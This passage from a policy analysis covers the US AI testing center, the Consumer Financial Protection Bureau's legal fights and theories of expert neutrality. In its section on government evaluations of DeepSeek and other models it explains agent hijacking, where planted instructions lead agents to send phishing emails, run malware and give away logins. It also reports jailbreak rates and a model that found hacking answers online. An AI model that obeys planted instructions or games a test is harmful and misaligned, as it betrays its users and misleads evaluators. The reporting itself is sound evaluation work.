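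Bonica's ratings were more than ten years old, and experts surveyed after the layoffs might have rated the agencies differently because of them. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, avoided this problem by using three AI language models released before the layoffs began. Wu asked each model which agency people perceived as more liberal in every possible pair of 123 agencies (7,503 pairs), then used a standard statistical method to turn the answers into a score for each agency. The scores correlated with the old survey at between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. With all three models, the more liberal agencies were more likely to have had layoffs, while budget and staff numbers had no significant effect.

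Wu then had one of the models compare the agencies as "knowledge institutions", or bodies that produce, spread or legitimize knowledge. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Education scored highest. A high score also predicted layoffs, even among agencies with similar ideology scores. This suggests that government research bodies may be at greater risk of layoffs, though nobody can check the new score against a survey from before the cuts.

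Wu's replication makes it less likely that Bonica's result came from outdated ratings. But Wu started from Bonica's list of agencies and their layoffs and updated it to May 2025, so the replication is not a separate test of the layoffs. The list records only whether an agency had layoffs, so an agency that lost a few dozen people counts the same as USAID. Wu does not claim that ideology caused the cuts.

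Neither analysis includes an agency's age, which could matter if liberal agencies also tend to be younger. Wu's most liberal and most conservative agencies don't suggest a simple pattern like that. His five most liberal include the National Labor Relations Board, which dates from 1935. Three of his five most conservative, the immigration enforcement agency, the border agency and the Missile Defense Agency, took their present form in 2002 or 2003. Adding founding dates to the data would test this better and would be fairly easy.

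### A new office inside an old agency

The US center is a difficult case for any theory about age, because it was a new office inside NIST, which Congress founded in 1901. The center had few established routines or outside allies, and some of its staff, such as Paul Christiano, had come from AI companies instead of rising through NIST. But it also worked within NIST's long-established scientific culture of measurement and voluntary standards.

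NIST's older culture may have made redirection easier. Most of the tasks that Lutnick set in 2025 involve measuring AI systems, writing guidelines or helping industry develop standards, and NIST's staff have done similar work in other fields for generations. By Wilson's argument, they had little reason to resist. He would expect more trouble over the instruction to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, which is closer to a trade negotiator's job. Comparing how much time the staff gave to each task would test this, but there is very little public evidence about that.

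Several features of the center could explain why it was easy to redirect, and most of them point the same way.

| Feature | The center in January 2025 | Evidence from studies of abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 months | Hazard peaks somewhere between the second and twelfth years |
| Legal basis | Created by the Commerce Department | About twice the hazard of agencies created by statute |
| Partisan origin | Created under Biden, inherited by Trump | A president of another party raises the hazard by about 67% |
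| Size | About $10 million a year | Little or no effect |

The figure for legal basis comes from Carpenter and Lewis's estimates. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) notes that researchers generally expect large agencies to be safer from termination but have found only a very small effect when they measure size by budget. It argues that people's impressions of an agency's size matter more.

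A single case cannot show which feature made the center easy to redirect. If it had been twenty years old, Lutnick could still have rewritten its tasks by press statement, as long as no statute prevented him. The UK institute dates from the same month, also began without a statute and also passed to a government of another party, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any of those features. The comparison does offer some evidence about size, since the UK institute had far more money and still got a new name in 2025.

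By June 2026, anyone the center had hired before June 2024 had at least two years' service, enough to complete probation under either rule. If the center had been easy to direct mainly because it was new, it should have been getting harder to direct as its staff gained job protection. Instead, administration officials simply instructed it to pause its public reports. Job protection makes a tester harder to dismiss but does not entitle the tester to publish. This suggests that, at least for that decision, the lack of a legal duty to publish mattered more than the center's age.

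The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a more useful comparison. It is among Wu's five most liberal agencies, but unlike the center, it had a statute, its own funding source and more than a decade of work behind it when Trump returned to office.

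## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a comparison

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis. Its founders expected banks and later Republican majorities to try to weaken it, so they gave it most of the protections that Horn and Shepsle associated with founders who fear their successors. New leaders have still changed its direction three times since 2017.

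### A design meant to outlast its founders

The bureau has its own statute, the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act gave it much of the consumer protection authority previously shared by seven federal agencies, along with some new powers, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a January report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The bureau examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets and many other lenders, writes rules, and can sue companies for refunds and penalties.

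Dodd-Frank also kept the bureau out of the yearly budget. The director decides how much money it needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, transfers that amount. The cap was originally 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses for 2009, adjusted for labor costs. Finally, the act put a single director in charge for a five-year term and let the president remove the director only for cause, on the same grounds that then applied to FTC commissioners.

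The Supreme Court ended the director's protection against removal in June 2020. Seila Law, a California firm that the bureau was investigating, had refused to hand over documents, arguing that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. Five of the nine justices agreed that Congress could not give this protection to a single official with so much executive power. Seven voted to strike down only the removal clause and keep the bureau. The Court left the protections of multi-member commissions in place, but removed those too six years later in *Slaughter*.

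The funding survived a similar challenge. In 2022 a federal appeals court sided with a payday lenders' association, ruling that the arrangement violated the constitutional requirement that Congress appropriate public money by law. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in May 2024. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for spending it, which Dodd-Frank does. The bureau therefore entered 2025 with its statute and funding intact, under a director whom the president could dismiss at will.

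### Mulvaney's changes and Chopra's reversal

Trump took control of the bureau in his first term without having to dismiss anyone. Its first director, Richard Cordray, resigned in November 2017 and left his deputy, Leandra English, in charge. Trump named his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, to run it instead. As a congressman, Mulvaney had supported abolishing the bureau. English sued, but a judge refused to remove Mulvaney, and she eventually dropped the case.

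In January 2018 Mulvaney asked the Federal Reserve for zero dollars for the next quarter. The bureau expected to spend about $145 million and had $177 million in reserve, so the request did not force any cuts. It did expose a weakness in the funding rules, which protected the bureau from a hostile Congress but allowed only the director to ask for the money.

Mulvaney also changed how the bureau described itself. In press releases, it had said that it made rules more effective, enforced them and helped consumers take control of their finances. The new version put addressing "outdated, unnecessary, or unduly burdensome regulations" first. In its strategic plan, the bureau promised to fulfill its legal responsibilities and go no further. In the spring of 2018, Mulvaney began calling it the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection, the name in the statute. His successor, Kathy Kraninger, abandoned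 the name change within two weeks of her confirmation in December. An internal analysis had reportedly estimated that the change would cost companies about $300 million to update their documents and systems.

The bureau announced about 55 public enforcement actions in 2015, about 36 in 2017 and only 11 in 2018. Mulvaney's first enforcement action, in April 2018, was a $1 billion penalty against the bank Wells Fargo, so he had not given up enforcement altogether. The number recovered to nearly 50 in 2020 under Kraninger. Trump was president in both 2018 and 2020, so a change of president cannot explain that recovery.

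Mulvaney benefited from protections that the bureau's founders meant for directors who shared their aims. He told a House committee that the law required him to appear before it but not to answer its questions. He also asked Congress to bring the bureau into the yearly budget, which would have weakened his own position, but Congress did not.

On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden asked Kraninger to resign, and she left that day. Her term had almost three years left, but after *Seila Law* the president could remove her without cause. Rohit Chopra, who had worked at the bureau in its early years, became director in October. He campaigned against what he called junk fees, and in December 2022 the bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion in refunds and penalties. Chopra needed no new legislation, because Mulvaney had reduced the use of the bureau's powers but had not removed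 them. Some of Chopra's rules did not last. A court blocked his limit on credit card late fees, and in 2025 Congress repealed his limit on overdraft fees.

### The orders to stop work in 2025

The second Trump administration moved much faster. Trump replaced Chopra at the end of January 2025, first with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a week later with Russell Vought, who, like Mulvaney, was also the White House budget director. The most detailed account of what followed is *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), by the inspector general who audits both the Federal Reserve and the bureau. The bureau's chief legal officer declined an interview because of pending lawsuits, so the report relies heavily on internal records and the staff's version of events.

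On 3 February, Bessent ordered staff to stop enforcement work unless he approved it or the law required it. On 8 February, Vought extended the order to supervision, and two days later he told employees not to do any work without written approval. The bureau paused 274 examinations and 80 investigations. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees being on leave for the whole period.

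The bureau also dismissed all 182 of its probationary and fixed-term employees and halted work on nearly all of its 525 contracts. One contractor ran the database that passes consumers' complaints to companies, and for more than two weeks the companies received no complaints. Staff had also been ordered to stop work, so they did not discover the problem until they returned.

On 2 March, Mark Paoletta, the chief legal officer, sent word to staff that they should be doing any work the law required and did not need his permission. Managers then had to work out which work that was. The research division compared its work with Dodd-Frank, concluded that nearly all of it was legally required, and resumed. Complaint handling also resumed, since the act requires a complaints unit with a telephone number, a website and a database.

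Supervision and enforcement recovered much less. Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to supervise companies but, as the Federal Reserve OIG points out, sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations, so leaders could reduce both sharply without clearly breaking the law. The bureau completed 200 examinations in 2024 and planned 64 for 2026. Examiners now had to read the company a "humility pledge" before each one. The wording of the statute seems to have mattered more than how important the founders considered the work.

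### The union's lawsuit

The National Treasury Employees Union sued on 9 February 2025, two days after Vought's appointment. On 14 February, the two sides agreed to a court order that barred dismissals, except for individual misconduct or poor performance, while the judge considered the case. On 28 March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the bureau to reinstate the dismissed employees, stop enforcing the work stoppage and withdraw its contract terminations.

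The administration appealed and partly won on 11 April. The appeals court allowed dismissals after a "particularized assessment" that the employees were unnecessary for the bureau's legal duties. Paoletta and two other lawyers reviewed the staffing and decided that 207 people could do the work of 1,623. The supervision division would have shrunk from 453 employees to 50. On 17 April the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 people and told them they would lose access to their computers the next day. Jackson stopped the layoffs on 18 April to examine whether the assessment met the appeals court's standard.

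In August 2025 a three-judge appeals panel ruled two to one for the administration. The majority held that employees must take disputes over lost jobs through the separate civil service system, and that the union could not challenge a general decision to shut the bureau down. The ruling had not taken effect when the full appeals court threw it out in December and agreed to rehear the case.

The administration then proposed smaller cuts. In March 2026 Vought approved a plan to keep 556 employees and dismiss 618. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026) put the cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining workforce. Both are right, because the bureau had about 1,700 employees in January 2025 and had lost more than 500 of them without any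 layoffs by March 2026.

On 19 June 2026 the appeals court sent the plan to Jackson for review and refused to let the layoffs begin in the meantime. In July she granted both sides' request to pause the case until two days after the Senate confirms a new director, or until 4 January 2027 if it has not confirmed one by 3 January. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that the order put the layoff plan on hold.

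### Two disputes over money

Vought also repeated Mulvaney's funding tactic. In February 2025 he told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money because its balance of $711.6 million was excessive. The administration later argued that the Federal Reserve had no money it could lawfully transfer.

That argument depended on the wording of Dodd-Frank, under which the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". Since 2022 the Federal Reserve had been paying more interest to banks than it earned on its bonds. A Federal Reserve that took in $100 billion and paid out $110 billion would have $100 billion from which to fund the bureau if "earnings" meant income, but nothing if it meant profit. In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, decided that it meant profit, and the bureau warned that it would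 run out of money early in 2026. Jackson rejected that reading in December and ruled that the bureau could not use it to avoid her injunction. Vought requested funds the following month.

Congress did more lasting damage to the bureau's finances. In July 2025 it lowered the funding cap from 12 to 6.5 percent, which reduced the most the bureau could draw in a year from about $823 million to about $446 million. In the 13 months to January 2026, the bureau spent $549.6 million, including $483.9 million on pay and benefits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls the lower cap a "durable constraint", since a court victory over staffing would not raise it. The 2024 Supreme Court ruling did not protect the bureau from this cut, because it confirmed that Congress may fund an agency this way but did not require Congress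 to continue.

### The bureau in late 2026

Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* that Vought's time as acting director ended on 1 August 2026 and that Paoletta took over. Paoletta had earlier concluded that 207 people could run the bureau.

Trump's nominee for permanent director is Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive. Johnson was Kraninger's deputy and had a lot of influence over what the bureau worked on (Sweet, 2026, *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent*). He told senators that he had an "open mind" about how many employees it needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). On 17 September, the Senate Banking Committee voted 13 to 11 along party lines to advance his nomination (Reuters, 2026, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*). He had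 apparently not taken office by December, since a plan to make all staff work from headquarters still awaited review by a confirmed director.

The courts had prevented the mass layoffs, but the bureau shrank anyway. GAO's second report, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that 679 people, almost 40 percent of the staff, had left through retirement or voluntary separation between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one enforcement case under the new priorities. In earlier years, including the low point under Mulvaney, it had started between 8 and 56.

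### The administration's reasons

According to a January GAO report, Paoletta said the bureau was responding to executive orders by finding ways to meet its legal duties as a smaller, more efficient operation. The bureau later added that it wanted to reduce the burden of regulation and respect the limits on its authority. In its report to Congress, it described most of the lawsuits it had inherited from Chopra as "agency overreach". In an April 2025 memo on priorities, Paoletta promised to focus on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, and particularly on harm to service members and veterans. Trump and other senior officials went further and called for abolishing the bureau, which they said was a politicized burden on free enterprise.

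The efficiency claim fits the events of February 2025 poorly, because paying more than a thousand people to stay at home saves no money. The bureau also told probationary employees in dismissal letters that their skills did not fit its needs, yet the inspector general found no performance problems among them. The claim about legal limits has more support. After March 2025 the bureau restored most of the work that Dodd-Frank specifically requires and cut mainly where the act leaves the director a choice. But it did so after the union sued, so the change may reflect what the bureau's lawyers thought they could defend in court rather than what its leaders wanted from the start.

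### Why one went to court and the other did not

| Feature in January 2025 | The bureau | The US center |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 years since its founding statute | 14 months |
| Size | About 1,700 staff and a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars | A small office with about $10 million a year |
| Legal basis | Dodd-Frank Act | Commerce Department decision |
| Source of money | Federal Reserve, at the director's request | Congress, through NIST |
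| Coercive powers | Examinations, binding rules, lawsuits and penalties | None |
| Relations with industry | Lenders had repeatedly challenged it in court | Developers had signed voluntary agreements |
| Access to the courts | A staff union and a list of legal duties | No statutory duty for a court to enforce |

The difference in legal basis most directly explains the lawsuits. To challenge the government in court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that courts recognize, and the government must arguably have broken a law. Bureau employees were losing their jobs, and Dodd-Frank listed work that somebody had to do. The appeals court's test for layoffs was whether an employee was necessary for the bureau's statutory duties. That test could not be applied to the US center's 2025 tasks, because no statute contained them. Howard Lutnick also dismissed nobody when he renamed the center and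 rewrote its task list, so it is hard to think who could have sued.

The second Trump administration also wanted different things from the two bodies. Its officials tried to dismiss nearly nine-tenths of the bureau's staff, but they gave the center new instructions and let it keep testing. A fair comparison of the statute's effect needs a case where the bureau's leaders did something similar to what Lutnick did, and Paoletta's April 2025 memo is close. In it, he told the supervision staff to halve the number of examinations and other reviews, and the enforcement staff to pay less attention to digital payments and peer-to-peer lending. The injunction did not prevent the bureau from adopting those priorities. Mulvaney had also changed the mission language and reduced enforcement without a court stopping him, so Dodd-Frank has so far been much better at keeping the bureau in existence than at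 preventing its leaders from changing its direction.

Officials probably wanted such different things for the bureau and the center because the bureau has coercive powers and faces a hostile industry. A lender gains directly if the bureau stops examining it or drops a lawsuit against it. An AI developer that dislikes the center's tests can decline to take part, so it has less to gain from closing the center. These differences don't explain why courts could slow the attack on the bureau.

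Age and size did little to keep the bureau from changing direction. It was past the years in which Carpenter and Lewis found the highest risk of abolition, but its enforcement work still stopped within days. Size may have helped indirectly, because with well over a thousand employees, the union had many members to defend and the planned layoffs were hard to carry out unnoticed. The bureau's special funding did not help much either once the director did not want the money.

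The statute did preserve the chance to change back. Chopra could revive enforcement in 2021 because the bureau still had its powers, and a future director will inherit them too, but with a much lower funding cap and far fewer experienced staff. By January 2026, the bureau's program for training and certifying examiners had been inactive for almost a year, so rebuilding supervision would take longer than reversing Paoletta's memo. A future Commerce Secretary could restore the center's original tasks in a day, but if any administration closed the center first, no law would require anyone to reopen it.

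## Expert neutrality and political responsiveness in technical work

A director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can decide which lenders its staff examine, but the examinations would be worthless if the director also decided the findings. Leaders can ask experts for what political scientists call neutral competence, meaning work done to the same standard whoever is in office, and responsive competence, meaning work directed to the current leadership's goals.

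### The argument between the two ideals

Herbert Kaufman argued in 1956 that Americans had wanted different things from public administration at different times. After decades of party patronage, reformers wanted neutral competence, so they put jobs under merit rules and gave work to independent commissions. This left many experts without anyone to coordinate them, so reformers then tried to strengthen presidents and governors. Kaufman expected the two aims to clash, because a president who leads the agencies will want a say in what their experts do.

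Hugh Heclo defended neutral competence in a 1975 article on the president's budget office, describing it as a way of serving politicians. A neutral official gives partisan leaders cooperation and honest advice, and stays uncommitted enough to do the same for their successors. By that standard, officials aren't neutral if they quietly work against a new president or tell him only what he wants to hear.

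In his 1985 essay on the politicized presidency, Terry Moe argued that because voters judge presidents on results, a president has little use for experts who are equally ready to serve his opponents. Moe expected presidents to want responsive competence instead.

In 1994 Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman asked whether civil servants can offer both neutral expertise and political responsiveness. Krause and Lewis (2024), in *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide*, draw on Aberbach and Rockman's later work to explain why this is difficult. Appointees want results within a few years, while career officials have to live with their agency and its outside supporters long after the president has gone. But a president also needs competent staff to carry out new policies, so cannot simply choose loyalty over skill.

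### Appointees and the quality of the work

Merit systems make hiring slow and dismissal difficult. According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, governments accept this because merit rules keep out unqualified people and give employees a reason to become experts. *Implementing Schedule F*, a research primer, reports that merit systems are associated with better performance and less corruption. It also finds no clear evidence that civil servants systematically use their discretion against presidents.

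David Lewis tested the effect of political appointees on federal programs with scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which George W. Bush's budget office used to grade programs. Programs under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored systematically lower than those under chiefs from the civil service. The appointees had more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was related to the scores. Career chiefs had more experience in their own bureau and stayed longer, and both were related to performance.

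The graders worked for the president who chose the appointees, so hostility toward the appointees is an unlikely explanation. But presidents don't assign appointees at random, and some may have gone to programs that were already in trouble.

The quality of state revenue forecasts is easier to measure, because they can later be compared with the revenue collected. If a state forecasts $10.4 billion and collects $10 billion, the error is 4 percent. *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas, 2006) compared how states chose the heads of their forecasting agencies and the staff below them. Agencies that filled one level by political appointment and the other by merit made the most accurate forecasts.

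This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's result, because most federal bureaus with an appointed chief also have merit-selected staff, one of the combinations that did well in the states. But a forecast is a single technical product, while a program's score also covers planning and management, where a chief's knowledge of the bureau may matter more.

Political rivalry may also make forecasts more accurate. Choi and colleagues found that state forecasts from 2001 to 2017 were less accurate when the governor's party also controlled the legislature, and they attribute the difference to political competition. Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2011) similarly argue in *Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions*, a follow-up to their own earlier study, that political context and institutional design limit what governments can do with a forecast.

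Krause and Lewis's 2024 paper covers 139 federal agencies from 2002 to 2022. It combines dozens of measures into a performance score meant to capture how competently an agency does the job the law gives it, regardless of what politicians think of that job. An agency counts as misaligned if experts rate it liberal and the president is a Republican, or the reverse. The paper compares each agency with itself over time because some agencies have harder jobs than others.

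In a president's first year, misaligned agencies did slightly better than aligned ones, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The gap was gone by the second year, and misaligned agencies were 0.18 behind in the third and 0.32 behind in the fourth. Only the fourth-year gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. Krause and Lewis report a total difference of about one standard deviation, but that figure adds together the changes from the first year to each of the three later years, so it is much larger than the gap in any single year.

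The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fits the pattern. Its score held up in Trump's first year but fell in his second, when Mick Mulvaney ran the bureau. Mulvaney added layers of review that reduced even the kinds of output he favored. Some of the measures rely on the opinions of people who work in or near the agencies, so a score could fall because staff were unhappy, even if their work was no worse.

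### Four choices in an AI evaluation

Neutrality matters more in some parts of a technical job than in others. An AI evaluation involves at least four choices.

| Choice | Who can properly make it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | Political leaders | Models they favor go untested |
| For which harms | Political leaders, with expert advice | Nobody looks for a serious danger |
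| By what method | Technical staff | The test produces the answer that leaders wanted |
| Whether to publish | Leaders, under a rule that they set beforehand | The public sees only welcome results |

The first two choices are about priorities. An agency with a few dozen testers can't examine everything, and voters can hold leaders responsible for what it examines. A government that worries about Chinese software may fairly test Chinese models first. The choice of method is different, because how often a model follows a malicious instruction does not depend on which party is in power. If each new minister could change the method, nobody could compare results from before and after the change.

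Leaders can have good reasons to keep a result secret, such as when publishing it would help attackers. But if they choose which results to publish after seeing them, the published results can mislead even when every test is accurate. Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally good and take ten fair tests. By luck, the American model leads by 4 points in five tests and trails by 4 in the other five. The average across all ten is a tie, but if leaders publish only the five tests the American model led, it appears to be 4 points ahead.

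In practice, choices about priorities and choices about method overlap. For instance, deciding which American models to compare with a Chinese one involves both.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The Trump administration had already made the first two choices. In the AI Action Plan, it asked the US center to study Chinese models, including their political content, and Howard Lutnick added adversaries' security flaws in his task list. The center, then called CAISI, has since published two main evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first, and CAISI (2026) reported the second.

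| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| Benchmarks | 19 | 9 for capability |
| Capability | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | About eight months behind |
| Cost | A comparable American model cost 35% less on average | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Agent hijacking | 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | Not reported |
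| Jailbreaking | Answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Not reported |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones | Not reported |

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Hijacked agents in the center's simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers it when it would normally refuse.

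Lutnick's statement went further than the report. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". As MeriTalk pointed out, the report called its findings preliminary, said that its measures "are known to have methodological limitations", and did not claim that any model was better overall. Lutnick may not have influenced the tests, but most people would have learned of the results through his summary.

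Supporters used the report to argue for legislation. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win votes for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared the spread of Chinese models to that of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later made the same comparison in a joint report, which warned that American businesses already use Chinese models widely and that removing such technology takes years. These are reasons for choosing to test a Chinese model, and they don't depend on how the center ran its tests.

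The harshest critic was Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the matter because he makes AI models without the usual refusals. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a "hit piece". He objected that the center had found no backdoors or spyware, had not compared DeepSeek with other open models or tested American models for American bias, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check.

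Some of this criticism is weak. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is itself open, meaning anyone can download and run it. Hartford also argued that a model running on one's own computer sends no data to China. That is a fair reply to fears of spying, but it doesn't address the risk examined in the hijacking tests, because an agent on a private computer can still read a malicious email and follow its instructions.

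He is right about American bias, but his point concerns which harms CAISI chose to measure. CAISI measures the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with, as it explained again when it tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It reported about 26 percent for Kimi in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Such a measure can be accurate about Chinese propaganda without covering American propaganda. The complaint about private benchmarks matters most for neutrality, and it came up again in 2026.

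### The evaluation of May 2026

The second report had a plain title and no quotation from Lutnick. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model the center had tested and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on most of the benchmarks it compared. The cost finding was awkward for the administration, which had said DeepSeek trailed on cost as well as performance.

The dispute was over the size of the capability gap. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas the center put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To combine its benchmarks, the center used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. The probability that a model solves a task is

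p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The center put the models' abilities on a points scale, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That difference means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of this difference to three benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on a set of hacking challenges, 34 on a programming test called PortBench, and 33 on abstract reasoning puzzles. It was never more than 7 points behind on the other six. The center weighted five subject areas equally, so those three of the nine benchmarks carry half the weight, while three mathematics tests share a fifth.

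Critics could also question each of the three, because PortBench is private, the center scored the reasoning puzzles differently from the public leaderboard, and it estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges. Brand and Lambert preferred an index from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the gap at three to seven months. They also thought the center's simple programming tools kept models from doing their best, though the center used the same tools for American models. But Lambert believes American models are further ahead than Brand does.

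The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said the center "likely has its own political agenda" and cited another index in which the gap stays roughly constant instead of widening. The article offered no evidence that anyone had influenced the tests.

Evaluators have a technical reason to use private benchmarks. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an independent analysis, estimated a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and found that public ones understate it by almost half. The center's estimate of eight months is therefore about what another evaluator would get from private tests. However, outsiders can't rerun those tests, and they can't check the scores against a later result the way they can check a revenue forecast against actual revenue.

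The center did take some precautions. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

CAISI's other reports are better evidence of neutrality, because several contain results that a partisan tester would have preferred to leave out. CAISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved three hacking tasks by finding the answers online, and that DeepSeek's R1 models had not done this on any of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 and resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks. In July 2026 the UK institute joined the US center in issuing an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, so testers who answer to a different government also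 checked the US center's work.

Experts can use a sound method to answer a question of limited use. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, argued in June that the government should study what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. A Commerce Secretary who wants American companies to lead cares how many months behind Chinese systems are, but a hospital can learn very little from that about whether a model is safe to install. The GLM-5.2 report came closer to what CNAS wanted, finding, for example, that the model never refused to help in ten tests of writing software exploits.

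The center's neutrality is least protected when officials decide what to publish. The Office of Senator Budd defended the center's public testing of Chinese models, saying that developers and businesses use the findings to avoid unsafe ones. Officials paused the center's reports in June 2026, and the two known exceptions since then both concern Chinese models. Those reports include findings that favor the Chinese developers, so officials do not seem to be releasing only comparisons that flatter American models. But if they continue to make exceptions only for Chinese models, the public will learn much more about the flaws of Chinese AI than about those of American AI, however carefully the staff run each test.

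## Leaving, objecting and quiet resistance by staff

In June 2026, officials told the US center to pause its public reports. Testers who thought the public should see the results could argue with their superiors, resign, leak to a journalist, work less hard or carry on. The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what people do when a company, an organization or a state gets worse.

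### How easy exit weakens voice

In Hirschman's account, unhappy customers or members of an organization can leave (exit) or complain and try to change things (voice). People can decide to leave without persuading anyone. Complaining takes time and may fail, so people tend to do it when they would lose a lot by leaving or when they think somebody will listen.

Easy exit weakens voice because the first people to leave are often those who would have complained most effectively. When a public school gets worse, for example, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools instead of pressing the public school to improve. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, delays exit and gives voice more time to work. Some possibility of exit still helps voice, since a manager has more reason to listen to an employee who might resign.

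Scholars disagree about how much power depends on being able to leave easily. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that people who can't easily leave have more reason to organize and speak up. He is objecting to recent work that, as he describes it, traces power entirely to the ability to leave easily.

Exit is also less complete for officials than for customers who switch brands, because an official who resigns over a policy still lives under it.

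### What staff did under Reagan

Golden applied Hirschman's terms (exit, voice and loyalty) to career officials under Reagan and added a fourth, neglect. She counted open argument, deliberate delay, leaks, whistle-blowing and sabotage as "voice". Loyal officials carry out a new policy because they agree with it or think it is their duty, while neglectful officials do so out of indifference or fear.

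She chose the Reagan years because theory predicted more resistance then than under almost any other president. She interviewed 70 current and former senior career officials from four agencies, mostly in 1990 and 1991.

| Agency | What most of them did | What seems to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Division, Justice Department | Argued openly; a sizable group left | Lawyers are used to arguing |
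| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Went along | Earlier defeats in Congress and the courts had made staff cautious |
| Food and Nutrition Service | Went along and avoided attention | Appointees had demoted two senior colleagues |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Cooperated, apart from a few who leaked and blew the whistle | A sense of duty, and fear of transfer |

The officials cooperated far more than they resisted, and Golden attributes much of this to how Reagan's appointees managed them. Appointees kept career staff out of meetings and wrote regulations themselves, so staff had less to leak. Many officials also doubted they could find another job.

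In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates studied how hard officials work, whereas Golden studied whether senior officials obstructed a policy. Brehm and Gates used surveys, observation and performance records from federal, state and local government, and concluded that supervisors' power to coerce has little to do with effort, and that the nature of the job, colleagues and the public matter more. This seems to contradict Golden, but an appointee can prevent obstruction by taking work away from officials, even though that does nothing to make anyone work harder.

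### How common covert resistance is

Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) studies officials who work covertly against their superiors, whom she calls "guerrilla employees". Her best-known example is Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, who secretly gave reporters information about Watergate. According to Nextgov's *Leaders urged to manage dissent* (2006), O'Leary thinks an agency that suppresses open disagreement encourages covert action. She recommends that managers respond early to dissent, and that new appointees take a two-day course on working with career staff.

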